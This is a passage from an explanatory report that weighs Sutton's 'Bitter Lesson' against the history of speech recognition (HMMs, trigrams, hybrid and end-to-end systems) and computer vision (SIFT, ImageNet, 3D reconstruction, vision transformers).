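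The programme may still have contributed through Dragon, CMU's early HMM system. Rabiner, one of the Bell Labs researchers who later popularised HMMs, writes in *First-Hand* that James Baker learned the method from papers by the mathematician Leonard Baum and brought it to IBM when he and his wife Janet joined the company. Jelinek instead traces IBM's approach to information theory (the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels), the subject of both his own doctoral thesis and that of his colleague Lalit Bahl.

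Jelinek remembers the contest much as Sutton describes it. He calls Dragon "clearly the best" of the systems and says the others used templates and hand-written rules. But Dragon did not take part in the final tests, and his sample sentences come from Resource Management, a task DARPA used in its later evaluations. Sutton may have been repeating a version that people in the field already believed.

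### How IBM replaced the grammar with statistics

IBM's recogniser looked for the sequence of words W that was most probable given the sound A:

best W = the W with the largest value of P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the acoustic model, which gives the probability of the sound if someone said those words. The second is the language model, which gives the probability that someone would say those words. A likely word can beat one that fits the sound better, as in the choice between "show me" and "show us" that separated an HMM from Harpy.

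At first IBM used an artificial grammar, as the DARPA groups did. In about 1978 it moved to sentences from its own business correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, so it needed a language model for real English. Stan Petrick, a linguist in the group, had promised to "just make a little grammar", but he never did. The group instead estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it by counting three-word sequences, called trigrams, in a large collection of text.

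Many reasonable trigrams never appear in the text, and a count of zero would make them impossible to recognise. IBM therefore mixed the trigram frequency with the frequencies of shorter sequences:

P(word | two previous words) = λ₃ × trigram frequency + λ₂ × two-word frequency + λ₁ × single-word frequency

The three λ weights add to 1, and the group set them automatically. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the text never contains "ship left port". If "port" follows "left" 2% of the time and makes up 0.05% of all words, its probability after "ship left" is 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.0005, or about 0.006. The formula contains no grammar, and it would work equally well for French or musical notes.

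Jelinek writes that his group was "sure" a grammatical approach would be better than trigrams, and they kept trying to build one. Adding parts of speech didn't help. Grouping word histories with decision trees did, but the group decided the gain didn't justify the extra complexity. Jelinek adds that the enormous amount of text on the internet has since made such models even less worthwhile. This is good evidence for Sutton, because people who wanted knowledge of grammar to help found that simple counts were hard to beat.

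In 1987 IBM paid the University of Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure of many English sentences, so that a program could learn grammar from these human examples instead of the hand-written knowledge IBM had used earlier. Jelinek preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists for this work, and he wanted more marked sentences even if their quality was somewhat lower.

### How HMMs took over the field

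According to Rabiner, only CMU and IBM used HMMs for speech until the end of the 1970s. Early versions sorted every slice of sound into one of a fixed set of types, which lost detail. In 1980 the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Baum had worked, invited a few outside researchers to a series of lectures on HMMs. The researchers from Bell Labs taught their colleagues, and the group worked out how an HMM could use continuous measurements of the sound. Rabiner's 1989 tutorial spread the method further, and by the early 1990s HMMs were the preferred technology for recognizing everything from single words to large vocabularies.

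HMMs could also learn efficiently from recordings without anyone marking where each sound began and ended. The program starts with rough settings and uses them to estimate which state produced each slice of the training speech. It then recalculates the settings from those estimates and repeats both steps. For example, if it estimates that a state produced 300 slices and that the model moved on to the next state after 60 of them, it sets the probability of moving on to 60/300, or 0.2. Each round's settings fit the recordings at least as well as those from the round before.

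When DARPA resumed funding, it avoided another dispute by agreeing on the tests with the researchers in advance. Wayne (1991), who managed the programmes, stressed their "objective performance evaluation" in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*. Every group worked on the same recordings, and a neutral government laboratory scored the results. The tasks became steadily harder, from Resource Management, with its small vocabulary and strict grammar, to newspaper text read aloud, then broadcast news, and finally telephone conversations (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2018).

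These evaluations did more than the 1976 contest to settle which method worked best. *Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* (Paul, 1990) reported that HMMs performed best of all the available techniques, and CMU's Sphinx-II had the highest accuracy in 1992. The National Research Council credits the evaluations with spreading successful techniques quickly to every participant, but adds that they may have narrowed the range of approaches people tried.

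Price's mid-1990s overview, *Combining Linguistic with Statistical Methods in Automatic Speech Understanding*, partly supports Sutton's account of the 1970s. She writes that funding shifted because statistical methods seemed to do much better with much less research investment. But she gives a more specific reason why the knowledge-based systems failed. Many passed speech through a series of modules, each of which made a final decision before the next one began. If seven modules are each right 90% of the time, the whole system is right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). HMMs delayed the decision until they had combined all the evidence, and faster computers let them keep more possibilities open. On this account, the problem was deciding too early, which a system can do whether its knowledge is written by people or learned from data.

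Price also reports that supporters of the knowledge-based approach dismissed the success of statistics as accidental and short-term. Sutton claims nearly the opposite, that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. In speech recognition after 1976, statistics had the advantage both early on and later.

### The remark about firing linguists

People often sum up this history with Jelinek's remark, "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the recogniser improves," but its wording and date are uncertain. *Very sad news* (2010), a blog post on Jelinek's death, notes that Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook gives a milder version, "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up." The textbook places the remark at a workshop in December 1988. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, has a third version, about firing "a phonetician/linguist", and dates it to a workshop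 in 1985.

The blog post adds that Jelinek, in a 2009 speech, more or less denied that any such thing had happened. According to the printed speech, IBM's management had lent the speech group three linguists because it thought the group would need them, and they later "returned to their original group". Jelinek also titled an article on the subject *Some of my Best Friends are Linguists* (Jelinek, 2005). The remark shows how some engineers felt about linguistics in the 1980s, but it was apparently not based on an experiment.

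### What people still supplied

Statistical recognisers of the 1990s and 2000s still contained a good deal of hand-written knowledge. Paul explained the division of labour in 1990. Researchers had efficient ways to set an HMM's numbers from data but no automatic way to choose its form, so they chose the form from their knowledge of speech. A typical system used the following:

- **A list of speech sounds.** English systems had about 50. People decided, for example, whether the quick *t* in "water" was a separate sound from the *t* in "top".
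- **A pronunciation dictionary.** It spelled out each word as a sequence of those sounds, such as *t, ey, b, l* for "table".
- **Features modelled on hearing.** The program measured the energy in a set of frequency bands, narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, because human ears distinguish low pitches more finely.
- **Questions for grouping sounds.** These told the program which neighbouring sounds were likely to have similar effects.
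- **The layout of the states.** Most systems gave each sound three states, for its beginning, middle and end.

The frequency bands follow the mel scale, which approximates how people perceive pitch. A common formula is mel = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700), where f is the frequency in hertz. A 100-hertz increase adds 119 mels from 200 hertz but only 24 from 4,000 hertz, so the recogniser represents the lower range in about five times as much detail. The recogniser then takes the logarithm of the energy in each band and compresses the results into a short list of numbers, usually 13, called cepstral coefficients.

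The grouping questions solved a problem of scarce data. A sound changes with its neighbours. The *t* in "two", for example, differs from the *t* in "tea" because the lips are already rounding for the vowel. IBM therefore modelled each sound together with the one before and the one after. With 50 sounds, that makes 50³ = 125,000 combinations, far too many to learn separately. A decision tree sorted the combinations into groups using questions such as "Is the next sound made with rounded lips?" In the usual version, phonetic experts wrote the list of questions and the program chose those that best fitted the recordings. Combinations in the same group shared a state, known as a tied state.

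More elaborate linguistic knowledge helped much less. Price reports that researchers struggled to get significant gains from modelling variations in pronunciation. Using separate models for stressed and unstressed vowels doubled the number of vowels and brought a slight improvement at best. Huang and colleagues found only small gains from adding alternative pronunciations to the dictionary. This fits Sutton's claim that adding knowledge eventually stops helping, though the basic dictionary remained essential.

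### Neural networks inside the HMM

From about 2009, researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft used deep neural networks to improve HMM recognisers. The networks replaced one component, the Gaussian mixtures, which described the range of sounds each state could produce as a combination of bell curves. Engineers built a hybrid speech system of this kind in five steps:

1. They trained an ordinary HMM recogniser with Gaussian mixtures.
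2. They used it to label each hundredth of a second of the training speech with one of several thousand tied states.
3. They trained a network to predict the label from the sound at that moment and just before and after it.
4. They divided the network's probability for each state by how common that state was in the training speech.
5. They put the results into the old recogniser in place of the Gaussian scores, and kept its dictionary, language model and search.

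The division in step 4 is necessary because an HMM requires a measure of how well a sound fits a state, whereas the network predicts how likely the state is given the sound. Suppose the network gives state A a probability of 0.6 and state B 0.3, but A makes up 3% of the training speech and B only 1%. The scores are 0.6/0.03 = 20 for A and 0.3/0.01 = 30 for B. The sound is better evidence for B, and A received the higher probability only because it is more common.

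Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan had already developed hybrids of this kind around 1990. Cohen, Franco and colleagues reported in *Integrating Neural Networks into Computer Speech Recognition Systems* that adding networks to a leading HMM recogniser made it both more accurate and less complex. Those networks were small, and most had a single hidden layer. By 2010 researchers could train much larger ones on graphics processors. This is one of the best examples in speech recognition of a general method that needed more computation than was available when it was developed.

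The most influential results came from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. Researchers score systems on it by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft trained one system with Gaussian mixtures and another with a deep network on the same 309 hours of speech. The deep network reduced the error rate from 27.4% to 18.5% on one test set and from 23.6% to 16.1% on another.

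More data could produce a similar gain without the network. A Gaussian system trained on about 2,000 hours had error rates of 18.6% and 17.1% on the same two tests, so the network improved accuracy about as much as using six times the transcribed speech. Collections that large already existed in the 2000s, when the Gaussian system described in *Advances in speech transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS program* used 2,100 hours in every component.

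Error rates on the second test then fell quickly, to 8.0% at IBM in 2015 and 5.1% at Microsoft in August 2017. Microsoft's result was slightly better than the rate it had measured for professional transcribers. Its system combined several large networks, but those networks still scored tied HMM states. The dictionary, the list of sounds and the phonetic groupings therefore contributed to the system that matched people on this test.

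Huang and colleagues saw this continuity as an advantage, since a hybrid could use decades of earlier work directly. They also noted that deep networks worked better with the plain energy in each frequency band than with cepstral coefficients, which researchers had designed to suit Gaussian mixtures at the cost of some information in the signal. Engineers therefore removed the last stage of hand-designed processing and let the network find its own features, though they kept the mel scale.

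Sutton calls deep learning the latest step in a "consistent direction" toward less human knowledge, more computation and more data. This is accurate for hybrids, but the change was small. The network replaced Gaussian mixtures, which were also trained on data, in scoring sounds. Hardly any of the hand-written knowledge disappeared at this stage.

### Removing the dictionary

End-to-end systems were a bigger change. A single network converts sound directly into letters or pieces of words, so nobody has to supply a list of speech sounds, a dictionary or phonetic questions. In one common method, the network outputs a letter or a blank for each slice of sound. The program then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks, so *c, c, blank, a, t, t* becomes "cat". Training increases the total probability of all the sequences that reduce to the correct text, and the network learns for itself when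 each letter occurs.

The network now had to learn from examples what the dictionary had provided. A hybrid system can recognise a word that never occurs in its training speech if the dictionary gives the pronunciation. An end-to-end system has to learn from other words that *ough* sounds different in "though" and "tough", so it should need more data. Early comparisons fit this expectation.

| Developer and year | Test | Training speech for the end-to-end system | End-to-end error rate | Hybrid error rate |
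|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2014 | telephone conversations | 300 hours | 25.9% | 18.4% |
| Google, 2015 | voice search | 2,000 hours | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Google, 2017 | voice search | 12,500 hours | 5.6% | 6.7% |

These experiments differed in more than the amount of data. Google also improved its end-to-end method between 2015 and 2017, and the experiments used different tests. Baidu's system, trained on 2,300 hours, reached 16.0% on its test, better than the hybrid in the table, but that hybrid was trained on only 300 hours.

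In 2019, researchers at RWTH Aachen University controlled the data better by training both kinds of system on LibriSpeech, a public collection of 960 hours of audiobooks. The hybrid made 15% fewer errors on clear recordings and 40% fewer on difficult ones. Its advantage was larger when they used only 100 hours. Hand-written knowledge therefore helped most when examples were scarce, as Sutton's explanation predicts.

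### What speech recognisers used in March 2019

On 12 March 2019, the day before Sutton posted "The Bitter Lesson", Google announced an end-to-end recogniser for the keyboard on its Pixel phones. It took up 80 megabytes and ran without an internet connection. In Google's conventional recogniser, the search network that combined the dictionary and language model with the speech sounds took up almost two gigabytes by itself. In this case, removing the hand-built parts made the system smaller and simpler.

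The release was an early exception among commercial products. In a survey written in late 2021, Jinyu Li of Microsoft reported that end-to-end systems led most research benchmarks but that a large proportion of commercial recognisers were still hybrids. Companies had spent years making hybrids fast and reliable, and they could easily add a new name to one by editing its dictionary. Research groups were also divided in March 2019. End-to-end systems already led on Google's very large collections, while the Aachen hybrid was about to set a record on LibriSpeech.

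When Sutton wrote the essay, most speech recognition products still used dictionaries and phonemes, but the field was moving away from them. His wording allows for this, since he claimed only that deep learning methods rely "even less on human knowledge".

### Recognisers since 2019

End-to-end systems have since learned from far larger collections of speech. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet with matching transcripts. That is more than 2,000 times as much speech as the Microsoft hybrid of 2011 used. Whisper has no pronunciation dictionary or list of speech sounds. But its developers wanted transcripts written by people, so they removed those that appeared to come from other speech recognisers, because learning from machine-made transcripts can make a system worse.

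In July 2025 NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen ranked first on a public leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, with an average error rate of 5.63% across eight sets of English recordings. NVIDIA trained it on about 234,000 hours of speech and connected its speech network to Qwen, a language model trained on written text. Qwen does the job that IBM's trigrams did in the 1970s, but it uses far more computation and was trained on far more text.

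The mel scale has lasted longest of the hand-designed parts. Whisper and Canary-Qwen both still convert sound into mel frequency bands, which are based on human hearing, before their networks process it. But the scale isn't strictly necessary. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025 for more than 1,600 languages, learns its own features from the raw sound wave. Meta first trained it on millions of hours of untranscribed speech, which reduced the number of human-labelled examples it needed for each language. For 78% of the languages, it got fewer than 10% of characters wrong.

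The leading speech recognition systems now use almost no hand-written knowledge, and greater computation made that possible. Over the same period, the human examples used for training grew from about 20 sentences per speaker at CMU in the 1970s to hundreds of thousands of hours of transcribed speech. By the standard Sutton applied to language models in 2025, those transcripts are also human knowledge.

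## Whether computer vision discarded its earlier methods

Computer vision gave up hand-designed features for recognising what is in a photograph, and most leading teams switched to neural networks within two years of a 2012 contest. But Sutton's "all this is discarded" was false when he wrote it. SIFT, a hand-designed method, was still a standard way to match photographs for 3D reconstruction in 2019, and it remains the default there in 2026. His description of modern networks as using convolution was fair at the time but soon dated, because researchers found from 2020 that networks could do without it.

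### Edges, cylinders and SIFT features

Sutton lists three early methods as if they were alternatives. In fact they came from different decades and did different jobs.

Edge detection compares the brightness of neighbouring pixels. If five pixels in a row have the values 10, 11, 10, 80 and 81, the differences are 1, −1, 70 and 1, and the 70 marks an edge. Researchers began working on this in the 1960s. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists John Canny's 1986 method among the field's landmark papers. Canny's method smooths the image to remove noise, keeps only the points where brightness changes most steeply, and keeps weak edges only if they connect to strong ones. The result resembles a line drawing, and another program has to work out what the drawing shows.

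Thomas Binford of Stanford proposed generalized cylinders in 1971 as a way to describe solid objects. A vase, for example, is a circle that moves up a vertical axis while its radius changes, and an aeroplane is a long tube with flatter shapes attached. A program could compare such models with the outlines in an image. Rodney Brooks, who later criticised Sutton's essay, built a system of this kind as Binford's student and used it to find aircraft in aerial photographs.

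SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, is much later. David Lowe introduced it in 1999 and published the full version in 2004. It describes small patches of an image in three steps:

1. It blurs the image by different amounts and picks out spots that differ strongly from their surroundings at some level of blur. This also gives the size of the patch.
2. It finds the main direction in which brightness changes in the patch and measures everything relative to that direction, so that turning the camera makes little difference.
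3. It divides the patch into 4 × 4 squares and records how strongly brightness changes in eight directions in each, which gives 128 numbers.

To match two photographs, the program looks for patches with similar numbers. It usually accepts a match only if the best candidate is clearly better than the second best. Suppose the best candidate is at a distance of 0.30 and the second best is at 0.60. The ratio is 0.5, which is below a typical limit of 0.8, so the program accepts the match. If the second distance were 0.33, the ratio would be 0.91 and the program would reject the match. This often happens with the windows of an office block, because they all look alike.

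### Learning in the older recognition systems

Recognition systems of the 2000s used SIFT to decide whether a photograph contained any car at all, rather than whether it showed the same car as another photograph. A simple version computed SIFT descriptions at thousands of places in each training image and grouped similar ones into "visual words". It then counted how often each word occurred in an image, and a classifier learned from labelled images how much weight to give each count for each category.

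In an invented example, three visual words happen to correspond to wheel rims, fur and leaves, and an image contains 40, 2 and 5 of them respectively. If the classifier has learned weights of 0.5, −0.3 and −0.1 for "car", the image's score for "car" is 20 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 18.9. People designed the way each patch is described, but the program learned the vocabulary and the weights from data.

The best systems were more elaborate but also passed hand-designed features to a trained classifier. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the winners of the annual contest they organised. In 2010 the winning team, from NEC, combined SIFT with another hand-designed feature and trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates categories by the widest possible gap. A team from Xerox won in 2011 with a more detailed summary of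 the patches and the same type of classifier. A University of Amsterdam team won that year's contest for locating objects, using a classifier it trained on a graphics processor.

Both sides therefore used learning, large labelled collections and, in at least one case, the same kind of hardware. They differed in how much of the system they learned. The contrast in vision is thus narrower than the one in Sutton's essay, but it is still real, because people had chosen the 128 numbers and training could not change them.

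### Convolutional networks before ImageNet

Convolutional networks, which replaced SIFT in recognition, are older than SIFT. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima described the Neocognitron, a network in which layers that detected patterns alternated with layers that tolerated small shifts in the patterns' positions. He based this arrangement on studies of cells in the visual cortex. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network with fewer than 10,000 adjustable weights on handwritten postcodes. They used backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to an error.

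*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) lists three design assumptions in convolutional networks:

- **Locality:** neighbouring pixels are more closely related than distant ones.
- **Location equivariance:** a pattern that moves across the image produces the same response in a new place.
- **Spatial hierarchy:** the network combines small details into larger structures over several layers.

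These assumptions greatly reduce the number of weights a layer needs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. A layer with one unit at each pixel position, each connected to every pixel, would need 50,176², or about 2.5 billion, weights. A convolutional filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels needs 25, because it uses the same weights at every position.

Researchers had convolutional networks a decade before SIFT, although Sutton's word "early" suggests that hand-designed features came first. It took more than two decades for those networks to win a major contest in general object recognition. As with the hybrid speech systems of around 1990, the idea came long before researchers had enough computation and data to show what it could do. That delay supports Sutton's explanation better than his own summary of vision does.

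### ImageNet and the change of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and the annual contest used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could give five answers for each test image, because a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five answers matches the label. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and cover only systems trained on the images provided. The winning team reported the 2015 figure.

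| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | hand-designed features, learned classifier | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | hand-designed features, learned classifier | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | convolutional network (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | several convolutional networks | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | Google | deeper convolutional network (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | 43% |
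| 2015 | Microsoft | residual network (ResNet) | 3.6% | 46% |

Many accounts give AlexNet's error rate as 15.3% instead of 16.4%. The lower figure is for a version that the Toronto team also trained on extra images.

The runner-up's score is the clearest evidence in the 2012 results. A team from the University of Tokyo came second using hand-designed features, with an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the winner's a year earlier. The teams from Oxford and Xerox had errors of 27.0% and 27.1%. This looks like the plateau that Sutton describes. The comparison between years isn't exact, because the organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart. But the 2012 winner and runner-up, which were almost ten points apart, were trained on the same images and evaluated on the same test.

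AlexNet had 60 million adjustable weights, thousands of times as many as LeCun's network of 1989. Its developers trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards made for gamers. Computation was clearly necessary, though a university group could afford the amount used. AlexNet also used a new technique called dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Nobody seems to have given the older systems a similar amount of computation, so we can't tell from the contest how much of AlexNet's lead came from computation and how much from its design.

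The later winners also needed new ideas about network design. GoogLeNet processed the image at several scales at once and used extra layers to reduce computation. ResNet had shortcuts around blocks of layers, a design later also used in AlphaGo Zero. Sutton's phrase "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances" is about right if it refers to knowledge of the visual world, but it leaves out a great deal of human work on network design.

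Edges did not disappear completely either. The first layer of AlexNet learned many filters that respond to edges at particular angles. Nobody designed these filters, which is the outcome Sutton would want, but their presence suggests that the researchers who had studied edges were right about their importance.

### Object detection before and after R-CNN

Detection is harder than classification because the program has to find every object in an image and draw a box around each one. Researchers score it by mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

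Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, report that results on PASCAL VOC, the standard detection test of the time, had plateaued for several years. The best systems were complicated combinations of hand-designed features. Their method, R-CNN, first picked out regions that might contain an object, using an older technique without a neural network. It then ran a convolutional network on each region and classified the result. They had few training images with boxes drawn around the objects, so they first trained the network to classify whole images, for which they had far more labels, and then adjusted it for detection.

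R-CNN reached 53.3% mAP on VOC 2012, a relative improvement of more than 30% over the previous best, which must have been about 41% or lower.

The ImageNet contest added detection in 2013. The Amsterdam team won with 22.6% mAP. Its detector used hand-designed colour descriptions of patches, and a convolutional network only to adjust the scores at the end. So a year after AlexNet, the winning detector still relied mainly on hand-designed features. R-CNN scored 31.4% on the same test, although it was also trained on the classification images. In 2014 Google had the best result, 43.9%.

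More training data explains only a small part of that rise. Russakovsky and colleagues reran the Amsterdam system of 2013 with the larger training set of 2014, and its score rose from 22.6% to 26.3%. R-CNN gained 3.1 points from the same change. Adding the classification images raised other systems' scores by 1.3 to 3.4 points. The organisers credit most of the 21-point improvement to better methods, which include larger networks as well as better-designed ones.

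### How abrupt the shift was

ImageNet contestants changed methods abruptly. Russakovsky and colleagues write that the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks in 2013, and almost all did in 2014. The winning error rate fell by the most percentage points in 2012, but it fell by a larger proportion in both 2014 and 2015. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, started a rapid improvement, and most of the gain came after the field had changed its approach.

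Across the wider field, the change took longer. In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) tried to measure it using papers from CVPR, one of the main computer-vision conferences. They randomly sampled about 200 papers from each year between 2005 and 2024. Three language models scored each paper from 0 to 10 on five questions, based on its title and abstract. The questions included how far the work relied on learning rather than human engineering and how well its method would scale with computation.

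The scores for learning and for scaling rose over the whole period, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, several years after AlexNet. The score for preferring search to hand-made rules did not rise in the same way, so by this measure computer vision adopted only one of Sutton's two general methods, learning.

Yousefi and Collins also compared each paper's total score with its number of citations. For papers from 2015, each extra point out of 50 was associated with about 15% more citations, and the scores explained 17% of the variation in citations. The scores explained much less in most other years, and almost nothing in 2021. The 2024 figures mean very little because the citations were counted in July of that year, about a month after the conference.

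The study has serious limits, some of which it acknowledges. No human expert checked the scores, abstracts leave out much of what a paper does, and the three models hardly agreed at all on one of the five questions. The prompt also explained Sutton's thesis to the models before they gave their scores. Its definition of search oddly includes gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly every neural network. On that definition, the search score should have risen with deep learning. It did not, which suggests that the models were responding to the words in the abstracts more than to the methods behind them. Even reliable scores would show only what researchers wrote about, not whether the approach they favoured worked better.

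### The people who labelled ImageNet

ImageNet depended on a very large number of human judgements. Its creators took their categories from WordNet, a dictionary database that people had organised by meaning. They collected candidate pictures from search engines, using queries in several languages, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to check whether each picture matched its category. By August 2014 the full collection had 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories.

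Several workers voted on each image, and harder categories needed more votes. Five people might have to agree that an image showed a Burmese cat, while far fewer would be needed for the label "cat". The organisers set the number of votes for each category by having at least ten workers judge a first batch of its images. When they checked 1,500 of the contest's test images themselves, they found five wrong labels.

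Adding boxes around objects took more work. One worker drew a box, a second checked that it was tight, and a third checked that every object had a box. The training images for the 2012 contest had about 593,000 boxes.

These labels are human examples, which Brooks counts as human knowledge. AlexNet needed a great many of them to train its 60 million weights, but they can't explain why it won in 2012, because the systems it beat had learned from the same labels. The result shows that learned features beat hand-designed ones given the same human examples, not that computer vision could do without people's help.

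Brooks also pointed out that labels may fail to teach a network to recognise an object's true colour. A network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign. A driver wouldn't make that mistake, he wrote, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Pixel values change with the light, so they have a complicated relationship to true colour, and Brooks thought that tens of millions of images were too few to learn it from. He would have built in the ability to recognise true colour.

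### SIFT in 3D reconstruction

Recognition is only part of computer vision. Another part is structure from motion, which works out the shape of a scene and the position of each camera from ordinary photographs. Mapping, visual effects and virtual reality all use it. *Review of Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction* (2025) describes the classical procedure:

1. Find distinctive points in every photograph, for example with SIFT.
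2. Match the points between photographs.
3. Discard matches that no possible pair of camera positions could produce.
4. Calculate the position of each point in space from the directions in which two or more cameras saw it.
5. Adjust all the cameras and points together until they fit the photographs as well as possible.

The last step, called bundle adjustment, makes this total as small as it can:

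total error = Σ ‖observed position − predicted position‖²

The sum includes every appearance of every point. If SIFT found a window corner at pixel (403, 304), and the current estimate of the scene puts it at (400, 300), the distance is 5 pixels and the corner adds the square of that, 25, to the sum.

SIFT was still competitive at image matching when Sutton wrote. A year after the essay, Jin, Mishkin and colleagues (2020), in *Image Matching Across Wide Baselines*, tested how accurately dozens of old and new methods recovered camera positions, and found that well-tuned classical methods could still beat those researchers believed to be the best. *Effect of Parameter Optimization on Classical and Learning-based Image Matching Methods* (2021) reports that changing one setting, the ratio test threshold, brought SIFT close to the leading results on another benchmark, although a pair of learned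 methods did best.

*Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys, 2026) describes SIFT as still the standard choice for finding matches. Schönberger wrote COLMAP, the most widely used free program for this work. COLMAP's *Feature Extraction and Matching* lists SIFT as the default and learned features as an option.

Researchers have tried to replace parts of the procedure, and more recently all of it, with learned methods. *VGGT* (2025) describes a single network that takes up to hundreds of photographs and directly produces camera positions, depths and 3D points. *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (Meza, Oswald and Sattler, 2026) compares VGGT and its successor, *VGGT-Ω* (2026), with COLMAP on 25 scenes with precisely measured camera positions. The table shows the share of photographs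 for which each method estimated the camera's direction and position to within a strict error limit and a loose one.

| Method | Within 1° and 5 cm | Within 5° and 10 cm | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 10.8% | 44.3% | 2 seconds |
| VGGT-Ω | 55.5% | 84.6% | 2 seconds |
| COLMAP with learned features and matching | 57.7% | 73.2% | 199 seconds |
| COLMAP with SIFT | 77.4% | 83.1% | 88 seconds |

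COLMAP with SIFT is clearly the most accurate by the strict limit. VGGT-Ω is slightly ahead by the loose one and about 45 times as fast. The strict limit matters for some uses, such as rendering new views of a scene. Meza and colleagues built 3D scenes from the estimated camera positions and rendered new views of them. In one set of scenes, the views based on VGGT-Ω had roughly four times the squared error of those based on COLMAP.

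Part of COLMAP's advantage may come from its highly optimised matching software rather than from SIFT. When Meza and colleagues used SIFT with the same matching software as the learned features, the best of the learned features outperformed SIFT. In *PySIFT*, however, Sivakumar, Rahman and Matta (2026) found that an improved SIFT beat the learned descriptions they tried, though they had a reason to look for SIFT's strengths because they were presenting a new version of it. They also found that a learned matcher can be useful alongside SIFT.

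These scenes also suited the classical approach, because the photographs overlapped well and the lighting was steady. Pan and colleagues tested harder cases. With ten photographs of a single object, often with little texture, a learned network called π³ scored 89.9 out of 100 at a loose limit, while SIFT scored 42.1. On tourist photographs of landmarks, the result depended on the number of photographs.

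| Method | 5 photographs | 10 | 25 | Full collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, with SIFT | 57.0 | 72.5 | 84.2 | 90.1 |
| π³ | 73.0 | 69.7 | 68.4 | 66.2 |
| Hybrid of both | 77.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

The classical method, with its hand-designed features and geometry, improved steadily with more photographs, while the network got slightly worse. This fits poorly with the thesis that general methods are the ones that make good use of more data and computation. The network also ran out of memory on scenes with thousands of images, even on a processor with 96 gigabytes. Pan and colleagues' hybrid did best overall. It uses π³ to reconstruct small groups of photographs and then refines the whole scene with bundle adjustment, partly on SIFT points.

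Pan and colleagues note that the training data for the neural networks that compete with classical reconstruction usually includes 3D models that classical programs produced. Stockfish's first neural networks similarly learned from scores that its hand-written evaluation produced.

Learned methods may still replace SIFT. VGGT-Ω achieved five times the strict accuracy of VGGT about a year later, and Pan and colleagues did not test the newer network. But *Refin3R* (November 2026) still describes learned reconstruction as fast and robust with few photographs but often short of local precision. Sutton's statement was wrong as a description of 2019, though it may turn out to be a good forecast for this part of vision too.

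Sutton wrote "all this is discarded" about computer vision as a whole, though it would be nearly true if he had meant only recognition. Recognition differs from geometry in how easily people can write down the rules. The rules for how a camera projects a point onto an image are exact and short, but nobody has managed to write rules for what makes something look like a chair.

Researchers disagree about whether such geometry is the kind of human knowledge that Sutton warns against building in. He includes "space" among the things to leave out. Vincent Sitzmann, a computer-vision researcher, has argued that 3D representations are hand-crafted and that networks that map images directly to actions will make them unnecessary. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) replies that three-dimensional shape is a measurable physical property, like the data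 from a medical scanner. It adds that networks trained on 3D data seem to need far fewer examples. VGGT, for instance, learned from at most about 20 million pairs of images and 3D points, whereas image generators learn from billions of pictures.

### Networks without convolution

In October 2020, 19 months after the essay, Google researchers introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It adapts the transformer, the design behind large language models, to images. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) explains how it works. The program cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches (14 × 14), each 16 by 16 pixels, then turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position. The network then treats the patches like the words of a sentence. In each layer, it updates every patch with information from all the others, and it learns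 which ones to give the most weight. That step has no built-in rule that neighbouring patches matter more than distant ones.

Whether this was an improvement depended on the amount of data:

| Training images | Result for the vision transformer |
|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet contest) | a few percentage points behind convolutional networks of the same size |
| 14 million to 300 million | level with the best convolutional networks, or ahead |

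The largest models showed their full benefit only when trained on 300 million images from a private Google collection. The Google researchers concluded that convolution is useful for smaller collections, but that a network can learn the relevant patterns directly from larger ones. They wrote that "large scale training trumps inductive biases". Inductive biases are what this report calls design assumptions.

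The crossover point depends partly on training methods. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes how another group soon challenged the need for so much data with a version called DeiT, which they trained on the ImageNet contest images alone, using better training methods. But their best versions also learned by imitating a convolutional network, so they gained some of the benefit of convolution through examples.

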